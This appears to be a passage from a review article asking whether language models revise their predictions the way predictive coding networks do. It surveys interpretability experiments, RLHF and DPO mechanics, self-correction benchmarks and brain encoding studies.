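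The sentence "The old man the boats" illustrates the consequence. "Man" looks like a noun until "the boats" shows that it is a verb, but the keys and values already stored at "man" do not change. The model can compute the correct reading only at later positions, by attending to the stored keys and values. A predictive coding network, by contrast, keeps revising the same state until its errors shrink.

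Generation also lacks an independent observation, because the sampling program draws each token from the prediction itself. If it uses the model's own probabilities, the second token will turn up 24% of the time, as predicted, and the differences between observed and predicted values will average zero for every token, however bad the model is. In real text that follows different probabilities, the average errors aren't zero, so only real text provides evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong.

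### Surprise at the token just read

When a model reads a prompt, it doesn't choose the tokens, so its predictions can be wrong. The usual measure of this error is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the surprise would be about 0.4, 1.4 or 2.4, depending on the token. If the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities, the average surprise would be their entropy, here about 0.83.

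G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that Llama 3.1 70B compares its last prediction with the token that followed. They grouped the vectors at layer 21 of 80 by how surprising the token just read was, then averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprise, so the vectors contain information about it.

To test whether the model uses this information, they pushed the activations in the first half of the model towards the average for one group. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise reduced it, by roughly as much as the surprise level they were aiming for. They also tried this with the model's representation of its own entropy, which they could read just as easily. Targets covering a range of 0.93 shifted the output entropy by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 in web text.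 The model therefore seems to use the surprise signal but not the entropy signal.

A second experiment used real tokens. G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed, appended one of several possible tokens, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). If S is the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in a chat model answering questions, the same model reading web text, and its base model. In all three cases, a token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about what came next. The constant β was near zero outside chats but strongly negative in them, so during chats the model grew more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

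This is the best evidence so far that a pretrained language model passes the second test, because the signal depends on both the prediction and the token that arrived. But surprise is a single number, so a surprise of 1.4 shows that a prediction was poor but not what would have been a better one. A predictive coding error also has a direction, which the network uses to change its estimate. G. and Lindsey measured a change in confidence, but they didn't test whether it made later predictions more accurate, as the third test requires. They also say they don't know how the surprise signal changes the entropy.

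It is also unclear how the model computes the signal. Layer 21 can attend only to what the layers below it computed at the previous position, so it can't compare the token with the final probabilities. It might use an unfinished version of the prediction, or estimate from the context how well the token fits. Rare words are more surprising on average, so part of the difference between the groups may come from word frequency.

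A chat model has little uncertainty about the next token when it writes its own reply. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on web text. Some of that gap comes from the type of text, so G. and Lindsey also had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each of the five had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama and chat models with about 2 billion parameters did not show this pattern.

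They suggest that the effect may reinforce itself. Training on replies makes the model more confident, so its own tokens are less surprising, which makes it more confident still. Even the base model's entropy fell as it generated text, provided the temperature was below 1. This differs from error correction, where the network's estimate moves towards the evidence, because the model becomes more certain after reading tokens that came from its own predictions.

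### Comparing a reply with an intention

The stored keys and values can also hold a record of what the model was going to write. When asked to think of a food and explain its appeal, the chat model tends to pick the same food each time, apparently before writing its first token. G. and Lindsey told the model that researchers might have written the opening words of its reply, and asked it to say afterwards whether they had. They then forced some replies to open with a different topic, such as haggis. Across five topics, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the answer "prefilled", meaning that researchers had written the opening.

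They then replaced the keys and values stored at the question with those from a prompt that did ask about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even after the reply was complete, so the model must have compared the stored intention with the text when it gave its verdict. This comparison didn't use the surprise signal, since changing only the part of the activity that represents surprise or entropy had no effect.

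This is a mismatch between an expectation and what happened, and it affects what the model writes next. But the model made the comparison to answer a question about its reply. The experiment doesn't show that the model would use the mismatch to bring the reply back to its original topic.

Another kind of error concerns whether a solution will succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) had models solve maths problems. They estimated the chance of a correct answer after each paragraph by letting the model finish the solution many times from that point. If 40% of attempts succeed when started before a paragraph and 80% succeed when started after it, the paragraph did 0.4 better than expected. Fewer than 1% of the neurons at a given layer were enough to predict these differences. In their examples, the activity of these neurons peaked when the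 model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

Xu and colleagues call these "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. They also found "value neurons", which track the chance of success. Silencing 1% of the neurons in one early layer, chosen for how well they predicted success, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Silencing random neurons barely changed accuracy. The researchers caution that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which could also explain the drop. The main evidence for the dopamine neurons is that a trained probe can read the error from them, so it is uncertain whether the model uses that signal.

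### Planning a later word

A model can also predict words further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the two-step answer about Dallas, also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and other candidate rhymes became active at the line break, before the second line began. According to Anthropic, the team had guessed instead that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

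When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The same changes at other tokens didn't affect the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that planning requires a model to represent a later word in a way that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this isn't planning in their sense.

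Qwen3 models were tested on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" requires "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made successful models worse at choosing "an". Boosting those features fivefold corrected many failures, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

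The same models planned much less in couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they rarely shaped the line to fit it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but when they swapped activations between prompts, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information.

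*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, with evidence that steering can change both the final word and the words before it in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because a model might be able to follow a plan without usually making one. Steering adds a signal to test whether the model can follow it, while Ma and Rui's test replaces the signal that the model formed on its own.

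When the model does plan ahead, later computation uses an earlier prediction, so planning passes the first test across tokens. But the planned word works as a goal, and the model makes the prediction come true by choosing words that lead to it. Some versions of predictive processing explain bodily movement in a similar way. The rhyme experiments don't show that the model measures how far a half-written line has departed from the plan.

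### Features for later tokens

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes two ways a vector could come to contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position for use at later positions. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. The study found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and more in larger models.

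Training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. When the model makes a poor prediction at token 50, backpropagation can adjust what it computes at token 20. Rofin and colleagues prevented this adjustment in small models trained on children's stories. These models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normally trained ones, which is like choosing among 27 equally likely tokens instead of 13. But they represented grammar about as well as the normal models, so models evidently don't need pre-caching to represent simple syntax.

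They also point out a third source of seemingly useless features. The same weights run at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others where it does nothing.

For Gemma 2 2B, which they couldn't retrain, they removed individual features at one token and compared the effects on later predictions:

Q = (total KL divergence in later predictions) / (KL divergence in the next prediction)

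A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.1 and all later ones by a total of 0.3 has a Q of 3. Features with a very high or very low Q were more often related to code and other formal material. This makes sense for high Q, since an opening bracket may matter most when the model has to close it many tokens later.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple readout to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. Features with a high Q contributed less to it than features with a low Q. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is also a good reason not to infer planning just because a probe can predict future words from a vector. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial grammars mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network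 prepared further ahead.

The model can't return to an earlier position to add information it later needs, so it has to store useful information there in advance. This pre-caching may partly make up for the fixed keys and values, but it is different from revising an estimate after the evidence arrives.

### Written reasoning as iteration

When a model writes out intermediate steps, it can apply the same layers to a problem many times. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a transformer can do this with just two layers. They studied tasks in which a state s changes with each new input x:

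s(t) = F( s(t−1), x(t) )

Parity is a simple case. The state starts at 0 and flips only when the input digit is 1, so it ends at 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The model reads the digits and an end marker, then writes each state as a token.

Suppose the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, at positions 1 to 4, with the end marker at position 5. To write the third state, the model has to combine the third digit with the second state, which is at the current position, 7. The first attention layer finds the end marker, and the first MLP uses the two positions to calculate which digit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second attention layer fetches the digit at position 3, and the second MLP combines it with the second state.

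| Step | Position | Current state | Digit fetched | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (end marker) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. When they trained two-layer transformers on such tasks, the expected attention patterns appeared. Blocking either layer's attention to its expected target reduced performance to near chance, while blocking all other attention did no harm. They then trained a model to copy digits and retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy within 20 passes through the data, so the circuit for stepping through the input is separate from the rule applied at each step.

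Small models don't always need the written steps. On inputs of at most 32 digits, models with vectors of only 32 numbers did better when they gave the parity directly than when they wrote out each state, probably because the position arithmetic is hard to fit into so few dimensions.

Written reasoning therefore provides the repetition that the fourth test requires, with the same weights applied at every step, but not the convergence. If the model writes 0 instead of 1 at step 2, the next two states become 1 and 0, and the final answer is wrong. The mistake never shrinks, whereas in the predictive coding example mistakes shrink because each update uses the observation again.

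An iteration head has nothing similar, since it takes the previous state as given. Cabannes and colleagues regard the need to pass the state through a token as a shortcoming of the architecture. A model can learn to write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, but this ability depends largely on fine-tuning. The correction is added as new text, so the mistaken tokens remain, and later positions can still attend to their stored keys and values.

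### Filling in text over several passes

Masked diffusion language models generate text in a different order. They start with a row of masks, which are placeholders for unknown tokens, and predict the tokens at all masked positions at once. A sampling program accepts some predictions, usually the most confident, and the model runs again on the partly filled text. Each position can attend to text on both sides.

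In the standard version, the model recomputes its vectors at every position on each pass, so its internal state at an early word can change in response to a later one. But an accepted word usually can't change, because common samplers predict only the positions that are still masked. Even "low-confidence remasking", a popular method, puts masks back only over predictions that the program has just rejected.

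Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for refinement inside a masked diffusion model, the 32-layer LLaDA-8B, in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Their diagnostics used only ten GSM8K problems. The vectors before and after a layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, which the researchers interpret as gradual refinement. But the similarity would also be 0.93 if a layer added something entirely new, in the form of a vector at right angles to its input and 40% as long.

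They also applied the logit lens at every layer and compared its top tokens with the text the model finally produced, which may itself be wrong. In the later layers, more tokens changed from not matching to matching ("fixes") than the other way round ("breaks"). Fixes have to outnumber breaks overall, because the share of matching tokens starts near zero and ends high. The more informative finding is that later layers mostly kept the tokens that already matched.

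The last layer's vectors changed little from one pass to the next, with a similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99. This is unsurprising, because the model filled in 128 tokens over 64 passes, or about two per pass. Still, the similarity suggested that the vectors from one pass, which ordinary samplers discard, might be useful in the next. Zhong and colleagues added an attention step that gives the first layer access to the last layer's vectors from the previous pass.

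In the main results, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.75% to 79.23% for the base model and from 78.62% to 83.47% for the chat model. However, the new versions were fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning problems, while the baselines had no extra training. An appendix gives a fairer comparison between models fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps.

| Model and benchmark | No extra training | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning with carried vectors |
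|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Countdown (number puzzles) | 11.72% | 14.84% | 21.88% |
| Base, GSM8K | 64.75% | 71.34% | 79.23% |
| Base, SVAMP (short word problems) | 80.33% | 82.33% | 82.67% |
| Chat, Countdown | 21.48% | 25.39% | 29.30% |
| Chat, GSM8K | 78.62% | 83.24% | 83.47% |
| Chat, SVAMP | 86.67% | 88.67% | 89.00% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the chat model's gain on GSM8K, and for about half of the base model's. The carried vectors still seem to help with number puzzles and to raise the base model's GSM8K score. Like the downward connections that Tang and Lu added, they meet only part of the fifth test.

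An older design comes closer to revising a draft. In *Deterministic Non-Autoregressive Neural Sequence Modeling by Iterative Refinement*, Lee, Mansimov and Cho (2018) built a translation model that predicts every word of its draft again on each pass. The same layers receive the source sentence each time, along with the draft and last activations from the previous pass. The model was trained partly to restore correct translations after the researchers had swapped, repeated or replaced words in them. It kept about 90–95% of the quality of a model that writes one token at a time, and ran two to three times as fast.

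Like predictive coding, this process repeatedly revises a state while the input stays fixed. It also runs until the result is stable, stopping when successive drafts are nearly the same. As with Huginn's stopping rule, a stable result can still be wrong. The network has learned to replace a flawed draft with a more probable one, but its design doesn't require it to compute the difference between them.

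## Fine-tuning on feedback

Lee, Mansimov and Cho's translation model could repair drafts because its training included damaged ones. Chat models are trained differently. After pretraining a model on text, developers adjust its weights using feedback on its answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses an explicit prediction error, and its ideal result has the form of a belief revised by evidence. But these are features of the training process, and the finished model may not revise anything while it runs.

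### How RLHF changes the probabilities

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. RLHF then takes three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A training program fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

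In the usual version, the difference between two scores r gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer B to answer A:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 0 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose B.

The third step needs a restraint. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a model earns the highest average reward by always writing the single best-scoring text. This would be true even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π0 gives the original probabilities of whole answers and π the new ones, training tries to maximize:

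J = average reward under π − β KL(π ‖ π0)

The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given change. The best possible probabilities, π\*, have a simple form:

π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is an answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose only answers A and B are possible, with original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The exponential factor is 1 for A and e², or about 7.39, for B. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.8 and 1.48, which add up to 2.28. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B.

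| Probabilities of A and B | Average reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (original) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 (optimum) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0 and 1 (always B) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always choosing B earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels the gain. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no other probabilities can do better than the optimum. It rewrites the objective as:

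J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. In the example, β log Z is 0.41, which matches the table.

### A belief revised by evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence. In the example, the original odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. The evidence favours B by a factor of 7.39, so the new odds are about 1.85 to 1 in favour of B. Korbak and colleagues also relate this to active inference, a branch of predictive processing in which an agent acts to bring about what its model treats as desirable.

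"Evidence" here has the unusual meaning of a reward, which reflects what people want. In the predictive coding example, the evidence was an observed fact that the network had predicted wrongly. Updating on a reward makes the model's answers more desirable but doesn't necessarily make its predictions of text more accurate.

Real training also only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in real RLHF runs, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

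Even an exact match would show only the new probabilities, not how the model computes them. A program could get the same probabilities by drawing answers from the original model and rejecting some of them. If it kept every B and kept each A with a probability of e⁻², or about 0.135, then 35% of the remaining answers would be A and 65% would be B.

A fine-tuned network could get the same result without first predicting A or detecting an error. If A and B are single tokens, it only has to add 2 to the score of B before the softmax, and it could add the same 2 every time. So a change in the output probabilities isn't evidence that the network revises a prediction within the forward pass.

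### Where the prediction error occurs

Training itself does use a prediction error, called the advantage. It is the reward that an answer received minus the reward expected for that prompt, V:

advantage = r − V

The training program makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some methods train another network to predict V, while others use the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The reward usually covers a whole answer, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes, although the program has to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens.

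In the example, the original model writes B 20% of the time, so V starts at 0.2. The advantage is then 0.8 for B and −0.2 for A. To see what happens later in training, one can include the penalty in each answer's reward:

r′(x) = r(x) − β log( π(x) / π0(x) )

At the optimum, A has become less likely, which raises its adjusted reward from 0 to 0.41, and B has become more likely, which lowers its adjusted reward from 1 to 0.41. The expected adjusted reward is therefore also 0.41, so both advantages are zero and training no longer changes the probabilities.

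RLHF resembles the settling of a predictive coding network, where an error drives changes and shrinks as they take effect. But in RLHF the weights settle, over many batches of answers, and the error concerns a score. The program that computes the advantage doesn't run when someone uses the finished model.

The model's activity may still contain a similar signal in the "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues identified. In a further experiment, the researchers had models write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and a program outside the model kept the one that a probe of these neurons rated highest. This raised average accuracy across three models on a maths test to 72.3%, from 66.1% with candidates picked at random.

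Xu and colleagues also compared two models that developers had trained separately by reinforcement learning from the same base model. The models' "value neurons", which track the probability of success, overlapped more than expected by chance. This hints that these neurons were already present in the base model.

### What changes inside the model

If feedback taught a model to refine its predictions across layers, one would expect new computation in those layers after fine-tuning. In OLMo 7B, the opposition between neighbouring layers arose during pretraining, so it can't be an example. Researchers have looked for other changes by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

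Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. They used Vicuna's output matrix and copied only the lens's learned translations. On text like LLaMA's training data, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on conversations. Fine-tuning had therefore barely changed the format in which the middle layers store information about the next token. But Vicuna was trained only to imitate example conversations, without RLHF. A lens also can't show whether the layers compute that information the same way as before.

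For training on preferences, the most detailed studies concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If the new model is the best one for some reward, then the probabilities reveal the difference between two rewards:

r(B) − r(A) = β log( π(B)/π0(B) ) − β log( π(A)/π0(A) )

In the example, this gives 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1, which is correct. DPO puts this difference into the formula for predicting people's choices, then adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the choices better.

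In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, training it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights changed very little: the cosine similarity between each original parameter and its fine-tuned version was above 0.99.

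After DPO, the MLP neurons that promote swear words and insults were still in the network but less active. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate these neurons. Multiplying the input weights of just seven of them by ten brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458, which showed that DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

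Lee and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 295 prompts that had originally led to a particular swear word. Certain MLP layers raised the word's probability sharply in the original model, but far less after DPO. The model seems to have mostly stopped forming the unwanted prediction. If DPO had taught it to correct itself, one would expect the word to become likely in the same layers as before and later layers to then suppress it.

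Toxic neurons account for a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in each of four models and set their activity to its average level after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. DPO had slightly changed the activity of neurons in every MLP layer. A little over half of the changes reduced toxicity and the rest increased it, leaving a net reduction.

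Yang and colleagues measured average activity over many prompts, so those opposing changes don't show that any neuron was correcting another's mistake on a particular prompt.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Comparisons from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning created many new features and erased some of the original ones, while reinforcement learning created fewer and left the original ones mostly intact.

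In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for solving maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activity into many features with only a few active at once, to track the same features through 13 stages of training. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the top. About ten features accounted for much of the change. The ones that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of a new step.

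Adding these features to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. But the score counted only answers in a special format, and accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored formatting. The features therefore mainly helped the model put answers it could already find into the required format. With 2,000 further training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

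*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguished what a model represents from what it answers. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". In every model, a simple probe could read the truth from the internal activity almost perfectly, yet several base models answered poorly. Fine-tuning brought their answers into line with what they already represented.

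When the task was to tell whether people or AI had written a German text, fine-tuning instead made the answers worse on average, though the probes again worked well. In the two models whose developers had published a version from each training stage, the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards.

In all these cases, fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly a model activates or uses features it already had. None of the experiments tested for a new error signal between layers, so they can't rule one out, but their results can be explained without one. Effective depth also didn't increase in the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning, which is further evidence against added refinement across layers.

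### Correcting an answer in writing

A model can refine its written text by writing an answer, reading it back and writing a better one, using many forward passes. It could do this well even if its layers never corrected one another within a single pass.

Early chat models were bad at correcting their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, often because it switched to another option that sounded relevant.

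Previous studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K with this error signal, which came from the researchers. Without it, the models changed right answers as well as wrong ones. In a predictive coding network, by contrast, an estimate with no error doesn't change.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models directly to correct their own answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

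Training the model to imitate successful corrections didn't help much. In one version, the model learned to give the same answer twice, so its accuracy was 55.0% both times. In another, it learned to fix the mistakes in its training examples but not the different mistakes it had begun to make.

Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with a bonus for improving between the first and the second. Revising now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the share of problems where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell to 1.4%, which implies that it corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of problems. The net effect of revising was 15.6 points better than in the untrained model, and 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model still fixed slightly more mistakes than before, so it hadn't just stopped editing. Its changes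 now depended more on whether the first answer was wrong, as the third test requires, although the revision took place in text rather than between layers.

Other developers rewarded only the final answer. This works for tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the result. The approach often leads models to check their work in writing. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made it widely known. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, began to re-examine its steps and try other methods during reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek hadn't first trained it to imitate worked solutions. Researchers call this behaviour backtracking, and in R1's text it often begins with a word like "Wait".

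### Self-correction by 2026

Results in 2026 are better than in 2023 but still depend heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models or model families without outside feedback. A second attempt improved the average result across models on every benchmark.

Revision helped most on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that share was as high as 13.25%. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little on those questions, improving from 34.2% to 35.4% on one expert-level exam. It may already have been checking its work during the first attempt.

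Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling more answers. The comparison matters because an improvement after extra attempts needn't come from finding mistakes. Huang and colleagues had earlier tested debates between copies of one model, which reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found less favourable results for 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, but it normally scores far higher on this benchmark. Its first attempt probably left too little room for reasoning. Zhang also warns that the records of these runs have gaps.

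The study gives a useful formula for the net effect of revision:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output initially answered 79.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. When revising, it corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points. A strong model therefore has to be very reliable at recognizing its right answers for revision to help.

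Models can also switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that take several internal steps before they answer. In 32% of cases, the leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps and was then replaced by another that also lasted. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in wording to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the right answer. This pattern is consistent with error correction, but it could also arise if evidence for the better answer builds up more slowly, with no signal that the first one was wrong.

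### Learned in pretraining or added by feedback?

Researchers disagree about where written self-correction comes from. Some think feedback training teaches the model a procedure that the base model lacked. Others think the base model already learned the procedure from text in which people notice and fix mistakes, and that feedback only makes the model use it more often.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence for a position between these two. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. They had both models read the same reasoning texts and recorded the activity at layer 10 roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracked. For each model, they subtracted the average activity from these recordings to get a direction. The two directions were similar, with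 a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model made it write words such as "Wait" much more often. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, and fine-tuning connected it to the behaviour. The direction didn't directly raise the score of "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract.

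The direction may not represent an error, however. It was active in much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracking happened without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only one part of the mechanism, in a single model. They didn't test whether the direction becomes more active after a real mistake than after a correct step, so it could equally represent doubt or the end of a line of thought.

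The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities comes from repeated sampling. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once. A single random attempt was correct 23.5% of the time.

These were fairly easy problems, and a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. It is also unclear what counts as a new ability. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution in about 11% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 90%. Reinforcement learning could produce that improvement without adding any new kind of step, and a user would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

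Du and colleagues also found signs that training did more than help the model use its existing abilities better. Removing a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning greatly reduced the trained model's accuracy, but adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Reasoning apparently depends on how the model updates such features from step to step. Longer training also improved accuracy even when formatting didn't count. The researchers cite some studies finding that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, and others finding that prolonged training extends what a model can solve.

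The evidence on written correction best fits the view that pretraining supplies most of the components, while later training connects them and makes correction reliable. Ward and colleagues' result supports this most directly, but their fine-tuned model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. Reinforcement learning from a base model, as in R1-Zero, might connect the components differently.

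## Comparisons with the predicting brain

All the evidence so far comes from looking inside language models or changing how they run. Some neuroscientists have compared a model's internal activity with brain recordings from people reading or hearing the same text. The two often match, and several research groups have cited this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting the next word. Drawing a conclusion about transformers requires the reverse argument, that if the brain corrects its predictions step by step and the model resembles the brain, then perhaps the model does so too. Both arguments depend on what exactly the model and the brain have in common.

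### How an encoding study works

Researchers typically play a story to people in an MRI scanner and give the transcript to a language model. The scanner measures blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Other studies use electrodes that surgeons have placed on the brains of epilepsy patients, which measure electrical activity directly and much faster. For each voxel or electrode, a program fits a linear map from the model's activity to the recording:

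predicted response = w · h + b

Here h is the vector from one layer of the model, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. With hundreds or thousands of weights, the map can fit noise, so the researchers test it on text they left out of the fitting. The basic score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses to that text.

No model could reach a correlation of 1, because a person's response to the same sentence varies. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the recordings allow, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.32, a correlation of 0.24 becomes 75%.

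In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues used this method to compare 43 language models on three datasets. The best model, GPT-2 XL, scored close to 100% on two of them and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories about five minutes long. These scores are relative to ceilings of only 0.17 to 0.32, so even a perfect score on the most reliable dataset means a correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

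Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with the match to the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, reached a similar result with 102 people and 400 separate sentences.

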